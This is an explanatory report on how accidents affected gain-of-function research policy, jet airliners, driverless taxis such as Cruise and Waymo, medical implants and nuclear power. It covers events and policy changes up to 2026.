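At first the CDC thought it might have exposed as many as 75 staff to anthrax, according to PBS's *As many as 75 scientists exposed to anthrax bacteria, CDC says* (2014). It later judged exposure extremely unlikely. The experiment could have used a harmless strain. The same laboratory had sent out live anthrax by mistake in 2006, and staff in 2014 did not follow the procedures it had introduced after that mistake.

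In July 2014 researchers at the Food and Drug Administration found vials of live smallpox virus in a cold room, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023). The vials should have been in a secure repository.

The third incident had begun in January, when a CDC scientist grew two kinds of bird flu on the same day and some of the H5N1 got into the H9N2, which causes only mild disease in poultry. Growing them separately, and disinfecting the cabinet in between, would have taken at least 90 minutes. CDC's *Report on the Inadvertent Cross-Contamination and Shipment of a Laboratory Specimen* (2014) used door and freezer records to show that the scientist, who was rushing to a noon meeting, had finished and left within 51 minutes.

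In March the CDC sent the mixture to a government poultry laboratory in Georgia, where chickens died unexpectedly. That laboratory identified the H5N1 and told the CDC on 23 May, but the CDC's leaders did not learn of it until 9 July. Both agencies had handled the virus only under high containment, and no person is known to have been exposed.

The journalist Talha Burki points out in an account of the dispute that none of these incidents involved gain-of-function experiments. The anthrax, smallpox and flu were all natural strains. The government still cited that year's laboratory incidents as its reason for pausing gain-of-function funding.

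The incidents were relevant to gain-of-function research because the risk from an experiment depends on both how likely the pathogen is to escape and how much harm it would do. They were evidence about the likelihood of escape, since they showed that experienced staff at leading laboratories cut corners and reported problems late. Gain-of-function work could increase the harm an escaped pathogen would do.

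The CDC responded to the incidents by addressing how laboratories kill, store and label their samples. It closed the two laboratories involved and stopped all biological material from leaving its high-containment laboratories until it had better safeguards. The funding pause was more than a response to the incidents. As Birkland would have expected, it targeted gain-of-function research, which critics had already singled out after the ferret experiments.

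### What the pause covered

The U.S. Government (2014) announced the pause on 17 October. It applied to projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses cause worse disease in mammals or spread more easily among them through the air. SARS and MERS are coronavirus diseases. By 2022, SARS had killed more than 770 people and MERS had killed nearly 900.

The U.S. Government (2014) set out the details in a list of questions and answers the next month. The pause covered every strain of influenza. It did not cover surveillance, computer models, work on isolated genes or tests on natural viruses, unless the work was likely to make a live virus more dangerous. The head of a funding agency could exempt research urgently needed for public health or national security.

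The government stopped existing projects under federal contracts but only asked scientists with grants to stop voluntarily. Grant holders who refused could still run out of money, because the pause also applied to continuation funding, according to the *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research.

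Laboratories that used private or foreign money could legally continue. The government encouraged them to join the pause but had no power to make them. American funding still gave it some influence abroad. Fouchier, in the Netherlands, had won approval for studies of two families of bird flu before the pause put the work on hold. In 2017 he hoped to resubmit the studies.

The NIH first identified 18 projects that the pause might affect and eventually counted 21. Its director, Francis Collins, later said that 10 of these had received exemptions, leaving 11, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*.

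### Three years instead of one

The government planned to finish within a year. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, would make recommendations in about six months, and officials would then write a policy in three months. The board delivered its final recommendations in May 2016, after 19 months, and the policy took another 19 months.

The board found that only a small subset of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need more oversight. It recommended a special review before the government funded any experiment that could produce a pathogen both highly contagious and highly virulent in humans. It also advised the government to look for ways to oversee such work regardless of who funded it.

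On 19 December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the NIH, adopted a framework based on this advice, and the NIH lifted the pause. Under the framework, an agency that wanted to fund an experiment of this kind had to refer it to a departmental review group, whose recommendations were not binding. The group considered whether the potential benefits justified the risks, whether the laboratory could do the work safely and whether researchers could answer the same question equally well with a safer method.

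HHS lists only four projects that the group reviewed. Two were bird flu studies that the pause had interrupted. The group approved them with changes in 2018, and they got their funding in 2019, six years after they first passed scientific review. The group rejected the riskiest parts of the other two projects, which it received in 2019 and 2024.

This could mean that few scientists wanted to do such experiments, or that the NIH did not refer many of them. The GAO found that HHS had never defined when an experiment was "reasonably anticipated" to produce a dangerous pathogen, so different officials could interpret the phrase differently. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say* reports that the advisory board was also concerned about how few projects the NIH referred. U.S. Right to Know campaigns against such research, but its description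 agrees with the GAO's.

Scientists could also avoid the review by changing their plans. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reports that an NIH committee let applicants modify or remove the experiments that would need departmental review. If many did so, the framework prevented more experiments than the tally of four suggests.

### The arguments over the experiments

In July 2014, shortly after the anthrax and smallpox incidents, the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and other critics formed the Cambridge Working Group. It called for scientists to stop creating potential pandemic pathogens until the risks and benefits had been properly assessed and the experiments compared with safer ones. The October pause gave the group most of what it wanted. Fouchier, Kawaoka and others supported a rival group, Scientists for Science, which argued that research on dangerous pathogens was essential and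 could be done safely.

Lipsitch worried more about a laboratory worker catching a virus and going home than about a virus leaking out of the building. Better buildings do little to prevent such infections. "Accident after accident has been the result of human mistakes," he told a reporter in 2017. He also argued that the experiments had done almost nothing to prepare the world for a pandemic.

Supporters replied that the same viruses could evolve in nature, without any containment. Samuel Stanley, who chaired the advisory board, called nature "the ultimate bioterrorist". If one sample of bird flu has a worrying mutation and a second sample has another, a virus with both could appear in the wild at any time. By making that virus first, supporters argued, virologists can learn whether it survives and spreads, and health officials can watch for it.

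The spread of H5N1 among American dairy cattle has since tested this argument in practice. By December 2025, the CDC had confirmed 41 human cases linked to commercial dairy herds since 2024. Researchers are checking the virus's genes for mutations that could help it spread between people, including some that the ferret experiments identified. Critics answer that a mutation found in a laboratory may never arise in nature, and that a different one may have the same effect.

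Of eight experts the GAO asked about the benefits of gain-of-function research, seven said it had advanced scientific knowledge, but the eight split four to four on whether it had helped produce vaccines and treatments. The GAO defined the research broadly, including, for example, work on vaccines designed to spread by themselves among wild animals, so an expert could credit it with a vaccine without thinking that the ferret experiments had contributed to one.

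Both sides accept that only dangerous experiments can answer some questions. Supporters think the experiments should be allowed for that reason. The 2017 framework tested whether there were safer alternatives, but Lipsitch thought this test was a loophole, because an experiment passes most easily when nothing safer could replace it. He wanted reviewers to refuse such experiments and the restrictions to cover privately funded research too. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, objected that the framework did not explicitly require the benefits to outweigh the risks.

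The critics have the better argument on the value of the results so far, since supporters struggle to name a vaccine or drug that came directly from making a virus more contagious. But the chance of an accident is also poorly known. The GAO found no illness or outbreak in the literature it reviewed that had definitely come from this research.

### Effects on research

There seems to be no good measurement of how the pause affected publications, careers or the movement of work to other countries. Making one would be hard because the pause affected 21 projects at most, so ordinary variation could easily hide its effect. Papers also appear long after the experiments they describe. In 2015, while the pause was in force, researchers published a study of an artificial coronavirus, part bat virus and part SARS, that could infect human airway cells. The GAO counts the study as gain-of-function research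 of concern.

The funding records suggest that the pause had a large effect on a very small field. If Collins and HHS were counting the same projects, two of the 11 projects without exemptions went through the new review and resumed. The other nine may have ended, dropped the disputed experiments or fallen outside the framework, which covered only pathogens likely to cause a pandemic.

Scientists on the two projects that later resumed kept their grants during the pause and spent the money on other research under the same awards. The pause never affected most work on dangerous pathogens. Between late 2017 and mid-2024, the NIH supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving a group of especially dangerous agents and toxins.

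Collins played down the change in 2017, pointing out that the NIH had funded some gain-of-function experiments throughout the pause. He had an interest in reassuring scientists, but the ten exemptions support his claim.

### After COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic made gain-of-function research a political issue, although nobody has established where the virus came from. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2024 that it might have escaped from a laboratory doing such research. One of the GAO's eight experts thought it was beyond reasonable doubt that the virus had escaped this way. Another considered a laboratory accident possible but found other explanations plausible, such as infection from wild animals.

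In May 2024 the White House science office issued a policy to replace the 2017 framework and several older rules. On 5 May 2025, as the policy was about to take effect, President Donald Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it and, in the same executive order, suspended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research in the meantime. Trump's first administration had lifted the earlier pause, so a change of party can't fully explain the new one. The obvious difference is the pandemic, and the unproven suspicion that a laboratory accident caused it was enough to change policy.

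The NIH suspended the affected projects in June 2025. The order gave officials 120 days to write the new policy, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). In September, Reason (2025) reported that they had missed the deadline. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline.

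| | 2014 pause | 2017 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Pathogens likely to cause a human pandemic, if enhanced | Any microorganism, infectious material or toxin that can harm people, animals, plants or the environment |
| Federal funding | No new money without an exemption | Extra review before funding | Banned for dangerous work; outside review for borderline work |
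| Privately funded work | Asked to stop voluntarily | Not covered | Not banned, but institutions with federal life science funding must report it |

The 2026 policy lists seven kinds of dangerous result, including making an agent more harmful, helping it spread, changing which species it infects and recreating an extinct agent. The ban covers experiments that aim to produce one of these results, do produce one or have a substantial risk of producing one, if they could also seriously damage society. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life science funding for up to five years. A ban on privately funded work would need a new law.

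The ASM, the main American society of microbiologists, said the categories were so broad that the policy would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation found the wording vague. These critics have a point, because "significant negative societal consequences" can include trade losses and harm to tourism, hunting or fishing, and cautious universities may therefore stop work that the government would have allowed. The policy does, however, explain how likely a result must be before an experiment counts as potentially dangerous, which the 2017 framework never did.

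The suspension ordered in 2025 remains in force until agencies issue their guidance and set up the new review system. The policy set deadlines of 18 October 2026 for a review board, 17 November for guidance to research institutions, and 16 January 2027 for agencies to finish their own rules. If they take until then, the suspension will have lasted more than 20 months.

Both halts were meant to be short, but both lasted well past their deadlines. In each case, funding could not resume until officials agreed on a new policy, so every delay kept the research stopped, much as delays had kept Japan's reactors off.

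The restrictions now extend beyond experiments that alter viruses. In October 2026 the NIH revived a network that studies emerging diseases but barred it from searching for new viruses in wildlife, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026). Researchers objected that the ban conflicted with the network's purpose.

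## Why some accidents end only a design or a company

The American government responded to the laboratory accidents of 2014 by restricting research that had not caused them. Many other accidents set back only one design or company. Britain lost its lead in jet airliners because of the Comet crashes of 1954, but jets still took over long-distance air travel. A collision in San Francisco in 2023 began the decline of Cruise, a driverless taxi company, but its main rival, Waymo, has since grown much larger than Cruise ever was.

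### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet, a British aircraft, became the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers when it entered service with the British airline BOAC on 2 May 1952. Exactly a year later, a Comet broke up in a violent squall near Calcutta, killing 43 people. On 10 January 1954, another broke up in the air and fell into the sea off the Italian island of Elba, killing 35.

BOAC grounded its Comets while engineers made dozens of changes to deal with every cause they could think of, including engine fires. Flights resumed on 23 March. On 8 April a Comet flying from Rome to Cairo broke up near Naples, killing all 21 people aboard, and the government withdrew the aircraft's certificate of airworthiness. The engineers had not identified the real fault, and none of their changes had fixed it.

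Researchers at Farnborough, the government's aviation laboratory, then put a whole Comet cabin in a tank and repeatedly pumped water into the cabin to imitate the pressure changes of a flight. The aircraft had already made 1,221 flights. After another 1,836 simulated ones, the cabin tore open from the corner of an opening in its wall. The cause was metal fatigue, in which cracks grow a little each time a part takes a load.

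De Havilland had tested for fatigue, and its test cabin section had survived more than 15,000 cycles. But engineers had earlier put that section under twice the normal pressure, which stretched the metal at the corners and left it more resistant to cracks than the metal in the aircraft in service. A public inquiry under Lord Cohen, a senior judge, heard the evidence in late 1954 and concluded that fatigue had destroyed the Elba aircraft and probably the Naples one too.

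After the grounding, no airline flew passengers by jet for more than two years, until the Soviet airline Aeroflot did so in September 1956. But manufacturers kept developing jets. Boeing first flew the prototype of its 707 in July 1954, three months after the Naples crash, and in 1955 Pan American ordered 45 jets from Boeing and its American rival Douglas. A redesigned Comet began the first transatlantic jet service on 4 October 1958, and the 707 followed three weeks later. De Havilland built 114 Comets in all, while Boeing built more than 800 707s and Douglas built 556 DC-8s.

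De Havilland might have lost the market even without the crashes. Boeing's 707 was faster than the redesigned Comet and could carry about twice as many passengers. Boeing was also selling the US Air Force a tanker based on the same prototype, which helped pay for development. But American airlines were willing to buy British jets when nobody else was selling any, as Pan American did when it ordered three long-range Comets in 1952. Without the crashes, de Havilland would probably have had several years of sales without a competitor, but not a permanent lead.

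### Groundings that ended in a repair

Two Lockheed Electras, large American propeller airliners, lost a wing in flight in September 1959 and March 1960. The US regulator let the Electra keep flying at lower speeds. Lockheed announced the cause eight weeks after the second crash and spent $25 million on changes. The regulator lifted the speed limits in January 1961. The repair kept the existing fleet in service, but airlines ordered few more Electras because by then they wanted jets.

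Boeing's 737 MAX had plenty of customers. Its flight software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time, so a false reading could cause it to push down the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally. This happened in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

Regulators around the world grounded nearly 400 Boeing 737 MAX aircraft. After 20 months, in November 2020, the US regulator cleared the MAX to fly again with software that compared readings from two sensors. Airlines had thousands more MAXs on order. The main alternative, the Airbus A320neo, had a waiting list of several years, so most airlines had little choice but to wait for Boeing.

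### Uber's crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving system killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the US National Transportation Safety Board's summary of its investigation, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. At 45 miles an hour, that left about 370 feet, nearly twice what an alert driver needs to stop. But the system never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.

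Uber had designed the system not to brake hard in an emergency and relied on a human operator to step in. The operator was looking towards her phone until about a second before the impact. The NTSB gave her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight of testing among the contributing factors.

Uber closed its Arizona test programme in spring 2018 (METRO Magazine, *NTSB releases preliminary report on fatal Uber self-driving car crash*, 2018). In December 2020 it handed its self-driving unit to a start-up called Aurora. Uber also invested $400 million in Aurora and received a 26% stake (Chapman and Hull, *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora*, 2020).

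The fatal crash in Tempe doesn't explain the timing of the sale well. Tech Brew's *Uber Offloads Self-Driving and Flying Taxi Units* (2020) reports that the deal valued the unit at about $4 billion, 45% less than when SoftBank, Toyota and Denso invested $1 billion in it the year before. Investors therefore still valued the unit at over $7 billion a year after the crash, and most of the known loss in value came later. The Associated Press (2020) links the sale to the pandemic, which had badly hurt Uber's revenue. The crash may still have put Uber further behind its competitors, making the unit easier to give up.

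### Cruise and its regulators

Cruise, owned mostly by General Motors (GM), was carrying passengers in driverless cars. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. It then started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise published an engineering analysis that found two errors. The car had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. It had also failed to detect that it was already in the outermost lane.

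More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day, but nobody mentioned it in those meetings. Staff planned to play a video and let it "speak for itself", but in three of the meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly.

On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because, it said, Cruise had not disclosed the dragging. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gave no end date. Cruise then halted driverless operations nationwide. It updated the software on all 950 of its cars about a month after the collision, according to Chapman (2024), in *NHTSA*, long before regulators trusted the company again.

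A law firm that Cruise hired found an "us versus them" attitude towards officials, but did not find that staff had intended to deceive them. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to giving federal regulators a false record with intent to influence their investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. The admission is stronger evidence than the finding of a firm that Cruise chose, although a company may accept a charge to avoid a trial. Cruise paid a $500,000 fine, in addition to an earlier $1.5 million civil penalty.

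Those sums were small compared with GM's spending on Cruise. *GM will no longer fund Cruise's robotaxi development* (Wessling, 2024) reports that GM had put more than $10 billion into the company since 2016 and was still adding money in June 2024. On 10 December 2024, GM stopped funding the taxi business, which it expected to save more than $1 billion a year. Its announcement cited the time and money needed to expand and an "increasingly competitive robotaxi market", but did not mention the collision (GM, 2024).

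GM's reasons are believable, since Cruise was expensive even before the accident. But the accident had made it harder for Cruise to compete, because its driverless service stopped while its rivals improved and won passengers. If Cruise had told regulators about the dragging at once, it might have been back on the road within months, and GM might have kept paying for it, at least for a while.

### Waymo's growth

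On the day California suspended Cruise, San Francisco's city attorney sought limits on every driverless car company. *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) repeated an earlier request for the state's utilities commission to reverse its decision allowing unlimited expansion. The city had a proposal ready, as Birkland would advise, but the proposal did not stop Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company. Cruise's conduct may even have protected Waymo by giving California a reason to act against one company instead of driverless cars in general.

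By September 2026 Waymo was operating in 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Bloomberg's estimates, cited in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026), add up to more than 3,600 cars in Waymo's ten largest areas. Waymo has over 1,200 cars around San Francisco alone, more than Cruise recalled nationwide. It also serves Phoenix, Austin and Houston, the other three cities where Cruise ran taxis.

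Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, its busiest month there so far, according to state data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The same data show that its cars carry no passenger for nearly half the miles they drive. The service is growing quickly, but it is hard to tell from the number of rides whether it makes money. In late October, Waymo announced almost 250 square miles of extra coverage in five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

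### How lawsuits over jaw implants affected other implants

Waymo did not depend on Cruise for anything. Companies that share a supplier are more exposed to one another's mistakes, as American makers of medical implants learned in the 1990s.

Vitek was the leading American maker of implants for the jaw joint. In the late 1980s surgeons found that its implants were breaking up and damaging bone, and in June 1990 Vitek, facing many lawsuits, went bankrupt. Patients then sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied the plastic. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of it, and DuPont's total revenue from the jaw implants had been a few thousand dollars. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but defending 651 lawsuits took ten years and cost over $40 million, or about $61,000 per lawsuit.

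DuPont stopped selling material for any permanent implant, including heart valves and pacemakers. Other large suppliers also stopped, some after similar lawsuits over silicone breast implants. In one survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared being sued.

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation*, use a simple model to explain why suppliers left instead of raising their prices. Suppose that the most any implant maker would pay for a unit of material is 1, and that a supplier charging price p sells 1 − p units. If each unit brings an expected legal cost of l, then

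profit = (p − l) × (1 − p).

The most profitable price is (1 + l) ÷ 2. With no legal risk (l = 0), the supplier charges 0.5 and sells 0.5 units. If l is 0.5, it charges 0.75 and sells 0.25 units. When l reaches 1, no price is profitable, and the supplier leaves the market. A company that sells most of its plastic to carmakers and textile mills loses almost nothing by leaving this market.

To measure the damage, Galasso and Luo sorted 46,645 American medical device patents from 1985 to 1995 into 2,696 narrow categories. They left out jaw and breast implants, so that they could see what happened to devices that had not failed. They then compared implant categories with other medical devices before and after 1990:

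| Patents per category per year | |
|---|---|
| Other medical devices, after 1990 | 2.06 |
| Usual gap between these and implants, before 1990 | −0.52 |
| Expected for implants, after 1990 | 1.54 |
| Shortfall | 0.56 |

There were 36% fewer implant patents than there would have been if implants had kept pace with other devices, which is different from a 36% fall over time. The gap opened in 1990 and had roughly quadrupled by 1995, as more suppliers left.

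Galasso and Luo compared American implant makers with foreign ones to check whether patients' fear of implants or makers' fear of lawsuits could explain the fall in implant patents. Foreign companies also faced American patients and courts, but could buy materials more easily from suppliers abroad. American companies' implant patents fell significantly relative to those of foreign companies. This is good evidence that supply mattered, though American companies probably sold more of their implants at home and so had more to fear from American lawsuits.

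The companies could also have moved their research to other devices, which would exaggerate the effect. When the researchers excluded companies that patented in both groups, the shortfall fell from 0.56 to 0.46, so switching explains at most about a sixth of it.

In 1998 Congress protected suppliers from these lawsuits if they had no part in designing or making the implant. Implant patenting recovered gradually, four to five years after the law passed. It never rose above its usual level to make up for the lost years, which suggests that companies had abandoned some inventions rather than postponed them. The suppliers' own patenting on plastics did not suffer, even at DuPont.

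The effects of lawsuits do not usually spread this far. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, a later study of leading medical device companies by Galasso and Luo, found that lawsuits reduced the number of new products from both the defendant and its competitors in the same category of device. The lawsuits did not affect other categories or slow patenting. The implant lawsuits probably had wider effects because they targeted companies that supplied the whole industry, while most lawsuits target the company that made the faulty device.

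### Six conditions for outlasting an accident

These cases suggest six conditions that help a technology survive an accident. Passenger airships and American reactors, both of which stalled, met few of them.

| Condition | Passenger airships | American reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers can find the cause and fix it | Nobody established why the hydrogen leaked, and the Zeppelin company could not get helium. | Investigators understood Three Mile Island, but the required changes were very expensive at half-built plants. |
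| A rival has a different design ready | No other country was still running a passenger airship service. | Nearly all American plants used similar water-cooled reactors, so doubts about one spread to the rest. |
| Users have no good substitute | Passengers could take an ocean liner, and from 1939 a flying boat. | Utilities could burn coal, and many did not need a new plant at all. |
| There are many small units | Germany had two passenger airships in service, and the fire destroyed one. | A single reactor could cost more than a billion dollars and take years to alter. |
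| The harm is familiar and limited | The fire was horrifying to watch but threatened few people outside the ship. | People could not see radiation and feared that it might poison a whole region. |
| Firms do not share a supplier, insurer or regulator that could stop them all | The United States controlled nearly all the world's helium. | One agency licensed every plant, and reactor owners share the bill for any very large accident. |

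The fifth condition comes from the psychologist Paul Slovic, who studied how people judge hazards in *Perception of risk* (1987). How much people dreaded a hazard and how unknown it seemed mattered most. Dread is strongest when people feel they have no control over a hazard that could kill many at once. A hazard can seem unknown because it is new, invisible or slow to do harm. Nuclear power scored high on both qualities. Two groups of ordinary Americans ranked it the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while a group of experts ranked it twentieth.

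Slovic argued that people also react to what an accident suggests about the future. A train wreck can kill many people and change little, because people understand trains. A small accident at a reactor can cause far more alarm if people take it as a sign of worse to come. The death in Tempe and the collision in San Francisco were shocking, but they resembled ordinary road accidents, and people did not take them as signs of a much larger disaster to come.

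The conditions also affect one another. The Comet crashes were especially frightening while nobody could explain them, so finding the cause reduced the fear as well as making the hazard easier to fix. Having many small units makes repairs cheaper. Cruise could write new software once and install it in 950 cars, while nuclear engineers had to plan many changes separately for each plant.

Whether an accident stops one design, one company or a whole technology depends partly on what regulators license. Aviation authorities approve each type of aircraft separately, so they could ground the MAX without grounding other Boeings. California gives each driverless car company its own permits. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's licensing pause after Three Mile Island applied to every plant.

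No single condition decides the outcome. Concorde was retired even though engineers had fixed its fault; few aircraft were left, and passengers could take an ordinary jet. Japan and South Korea, which had few good alternatives, kept building reactors after Chernobyl even though reactors are large and widely feared. With six conditions and only about ten cases, it is easy to explain any outcome afterwards. A fairer test would score a technology on these conditions before it has an accident, then compare the score with the outcome.

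Driverless taxis do not fit this pattern well. They survived in San Francisco after the Cruise collision even though their passengers had an almost perfect substitute, a taxi with a driver. They survived because Waymo kept running and its owner could afford years of losses, which suggests that a rich and patient rival can make up for weak demand.

The implants fit the list even worse. The faulty jaw implant was one company's product, other makers had different devices, and a patient who needs a heart valve has no good substitute. Judging by the first five conditions, the damage should have stayed with jaw and breast implants. Only the shared suppliers explain why it spread, and that condition is on the list because of this case, so the case can't also be evidence that the list works.

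## How long the nuclear stalls lasted: reversals up to 2026

American implant makers were back to their usual rate of patenting about five years after Congress protected their suppliers. Nuclear power has recovered much more slowly. By 2026 several governments had dropped their phase-outs or begun to reverse them, but none had completed a new reactor as a result.

News reports call very different events a nuclear comeback. A parliament can repeal a ban in one vote, but reopening a closed plant takes years and building a new one can take nearly two decades. The table separates these events. It draws mainly on *Nuclear energy worldwide 2026* (GRS, 2026), a survey by a German nuclear safety organisation, and *The Nuclear Renaissance* (Couture and van de Wiel, 2026), a sceptical report from the consultancy E3 Analytics.

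| Country | Law or policy, 2026 | Closed reactors restarted | New reactors connected since 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | No ban; government wants restarts and a few replacements | 15 | None |
| Germany | Phase-out stands | None | None |
| Belgium | Phase-out repealed in 2025 | None | None |
| Italy | Lower house passed an enabling law in June | None | None |
| Switzerland | Ban on new plants in force, but under discussion | None | None |
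| Sweden | New reactors allowed; 12 planned by 2045 | None | None |
| Taiwan | Phase-out completed in 2025; first steps towards reversing it | None | None |
| United States | No federal ban; federal loans for restarts | None yet; three in preparation | Three |

### Japan's 15 restarts

Japan had no nuclear phase-out law to repeal. By the end of August 2026, owners had restarted 15 of the 54 reactors the country had before the Fukushima accident, according to Nippon.com's *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026). The latest was Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, which restarted in January after nearly 14 years offline. It was the first restart by TEPCO, which also owns Fukushima Daiichi.

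Another 18 Japanese reactors were still idle in mid-2026, according to *Nuclear power's quarter-century of stagnation has no end in sight* (Green, 2026). The remaining 21 have closed permanently. Since restarts resumed in 2015, owners have brought back about 1.4 reactors a year. At that pace, restarting the idle reactors would take until about 2039, and they are probably harder to restart than the earlier ones.

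News from the autumn of 2026 supports this. TEPCO had planned to restart a second reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, but Haberler's *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026) reports a delay of more than a year because the company is behind on a building meant to protect the reactor from terrorist attack. At Tokai 2, north of Tokyo, the owner found in 2023 that concrete had not filled parts of a new seawall's foundations. It had to change the design and now expects to finish its safety work in February 2029 instead of December 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *東海第二原発の安全対策工事、終了を2029年2月に延期* (2026).

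In January 2026 it emerged that Chubu Electric had falsified data on how well its Hamaoka nuclear plant, on the coast southwest of Tokyo, would withstand earthquakes. In September the company withdrew its application to restart two reactors there, and its president and chairman resigned.

In July 2026 Japan's government announced a policy of replacing two to five reactors by the 2040s. The power companies that would have to build the new ones are hesitant, according to *Japans Pläne für neue Atomreaktoren stoßen bei Stromkonzernen auf Zurückhaltung* (Ziegler, 2026).

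### Repeals in Europe, and Taiwan

On 15 May 2025 the Belgian parliament repealed its 2003 phase-out law by 102 votes to 8, with 31 abstentions. Belgium closed three reactors that year anyway, two of them after the vote. Their owner, the French company Engie, still did not want to keep them. Dell'Anna and Zaba report in *Which EU countries could reverse their nuclear energy phaseouts?* that Engie opposed the government's plans and preferred to invest in wind, solar, batteries and gas.

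The government therefore signed a letter of intent on 30 April 2026 to buy all seven of Engie's Belgian reactors and take on their staff and the cost of dealing with their waste (Turki, 2026, *Belgium seeks nationalization of nuclear power plants*). Only two of the seven still run, and are due to continue until the end of 2035. The agreement would suspend plans to dismantle the other five.

Italy is at an earlier stage. Its voters rejected nuclear power for a second time in 2011, after Fukushima. On 4 June 2026 the Chamber of Deputies passed a law that would let the government write detailed rules for new plants. The country has had no working reactor since 1990, so even a quick return to nuclear power would come after a gap of more than 40 years.

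Changing the law in Sweden has achieved little without a buyer for new reactors. Parliament voted in 2010 to let companies replace old reactors, but by 2026 nobody had started building one. A 2023 government roadmap proposes two by the 2030s and ten more by 2045. Denmark's parliament ruled out nuclear power in 1985, a year before Chernobyl, and in 2025 the government announced a study of newer kinds of reactor.

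Germany has kept its phase-out. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in March 2026 that Europe's turn away from nuclear power had been a "strategic mistake". She was a minister in the German government that ordered the closures in 2011.

Taiwan shut its last reactor in 2025 and was reconsidering a year later. *World Nuclear Industry Status Report 2026 is out* (nuclear-news, 2026) says Taiwan "initiated a potential reversal".

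### Vogtle and the American restarts

The United States has completed three reactors since 2011. Watts Bar 2, which opened in 2016, was left over from the 1970s. The other two, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late. They were the first American reactors ordered after Three Mile Island to be completed, 45 years after the last orders of the old boom. They cost about $35 billion, roughly two and a half times the original budget.

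Owners are trying to revive three closed plants. The Associated Press's *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026) reports that the Department of Energy is lending them up to $4.4 billion to restore 2.25 gigawatts. That is about $2,000 of federal lending per kilowatt, while Vogtle cost $15,900 per kilowatt to build. This comparison makes the restarts look better than they are, because the loans don't cover all their costs and the reactors are old, but the gap is wide enough to explain why companies prefer restarts to new plants.

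No commercial reactor is known to have generated electricity again after its owner began decommissioning it. Palisades, in Michigan, has come closest to doing so. It closed in 2022 and regained its operating status in August 2025. Its owner, Holtec, began loading fuel in August 2026 but stopped when a fuel assembly tilted out of position. The reactor was still not producing power in mid-October, although GRS lists it as back on the grid.

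Three Mile Island's undamaged Unit 1, now called the Crane Clean Energy Center, closed in 2019. Microsoft has agreed to buy its electricity for 20 years. In July 2026 federal regulators said the plant was on track to restart by the middle of 2027 (The Express, *Concern persists as former Three Mile Island nuclear plant progresses toward 2027*, 2026). Its owner, Constellation, has promised only "before the end of 2027" (Acharya, *Three Mile Island restart closes in on NRC approval*, 2026). In September the regulators concluded that restarting it would have no significant environmental impact (World Nuclear News, *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart*, 2026). The third plant, Duane Arnold in Iowa, closed in 2020 and is due to restart in 2029.

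All three plants closed largely because their electricity cost too much, and they are returning because buyers are now willing to pay for it. So a restart at Three Mile Island would not undo any effect of the 1979 accident.

### What ended the stalls

Energy prices and supply crises explain the European reversals best. Turki attributes Belgium's repeal, and its earlier attempts to keep old reactors open, to the surge in prices after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. In 2026 a war in Iran and a blockade of the Strait of Hormuz raised prices again. Belgian energy prices were rising at 10.6% a year in April, when the government agreed to negotiate for the reactors.

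Reversals depend on government support as well as high prices. Germany went through the same gas crisis but still closed its last reactors in 2023. Belgium repealed its phase-out a few months after a new coalition took office, and party politics also partly explains Taiwan's reversal. In the United States, a change of government made little difference. Joe Biden's administration approved a $1.5 billion loan for Palisades in 2024, and Donald Trump's kept paying it out.

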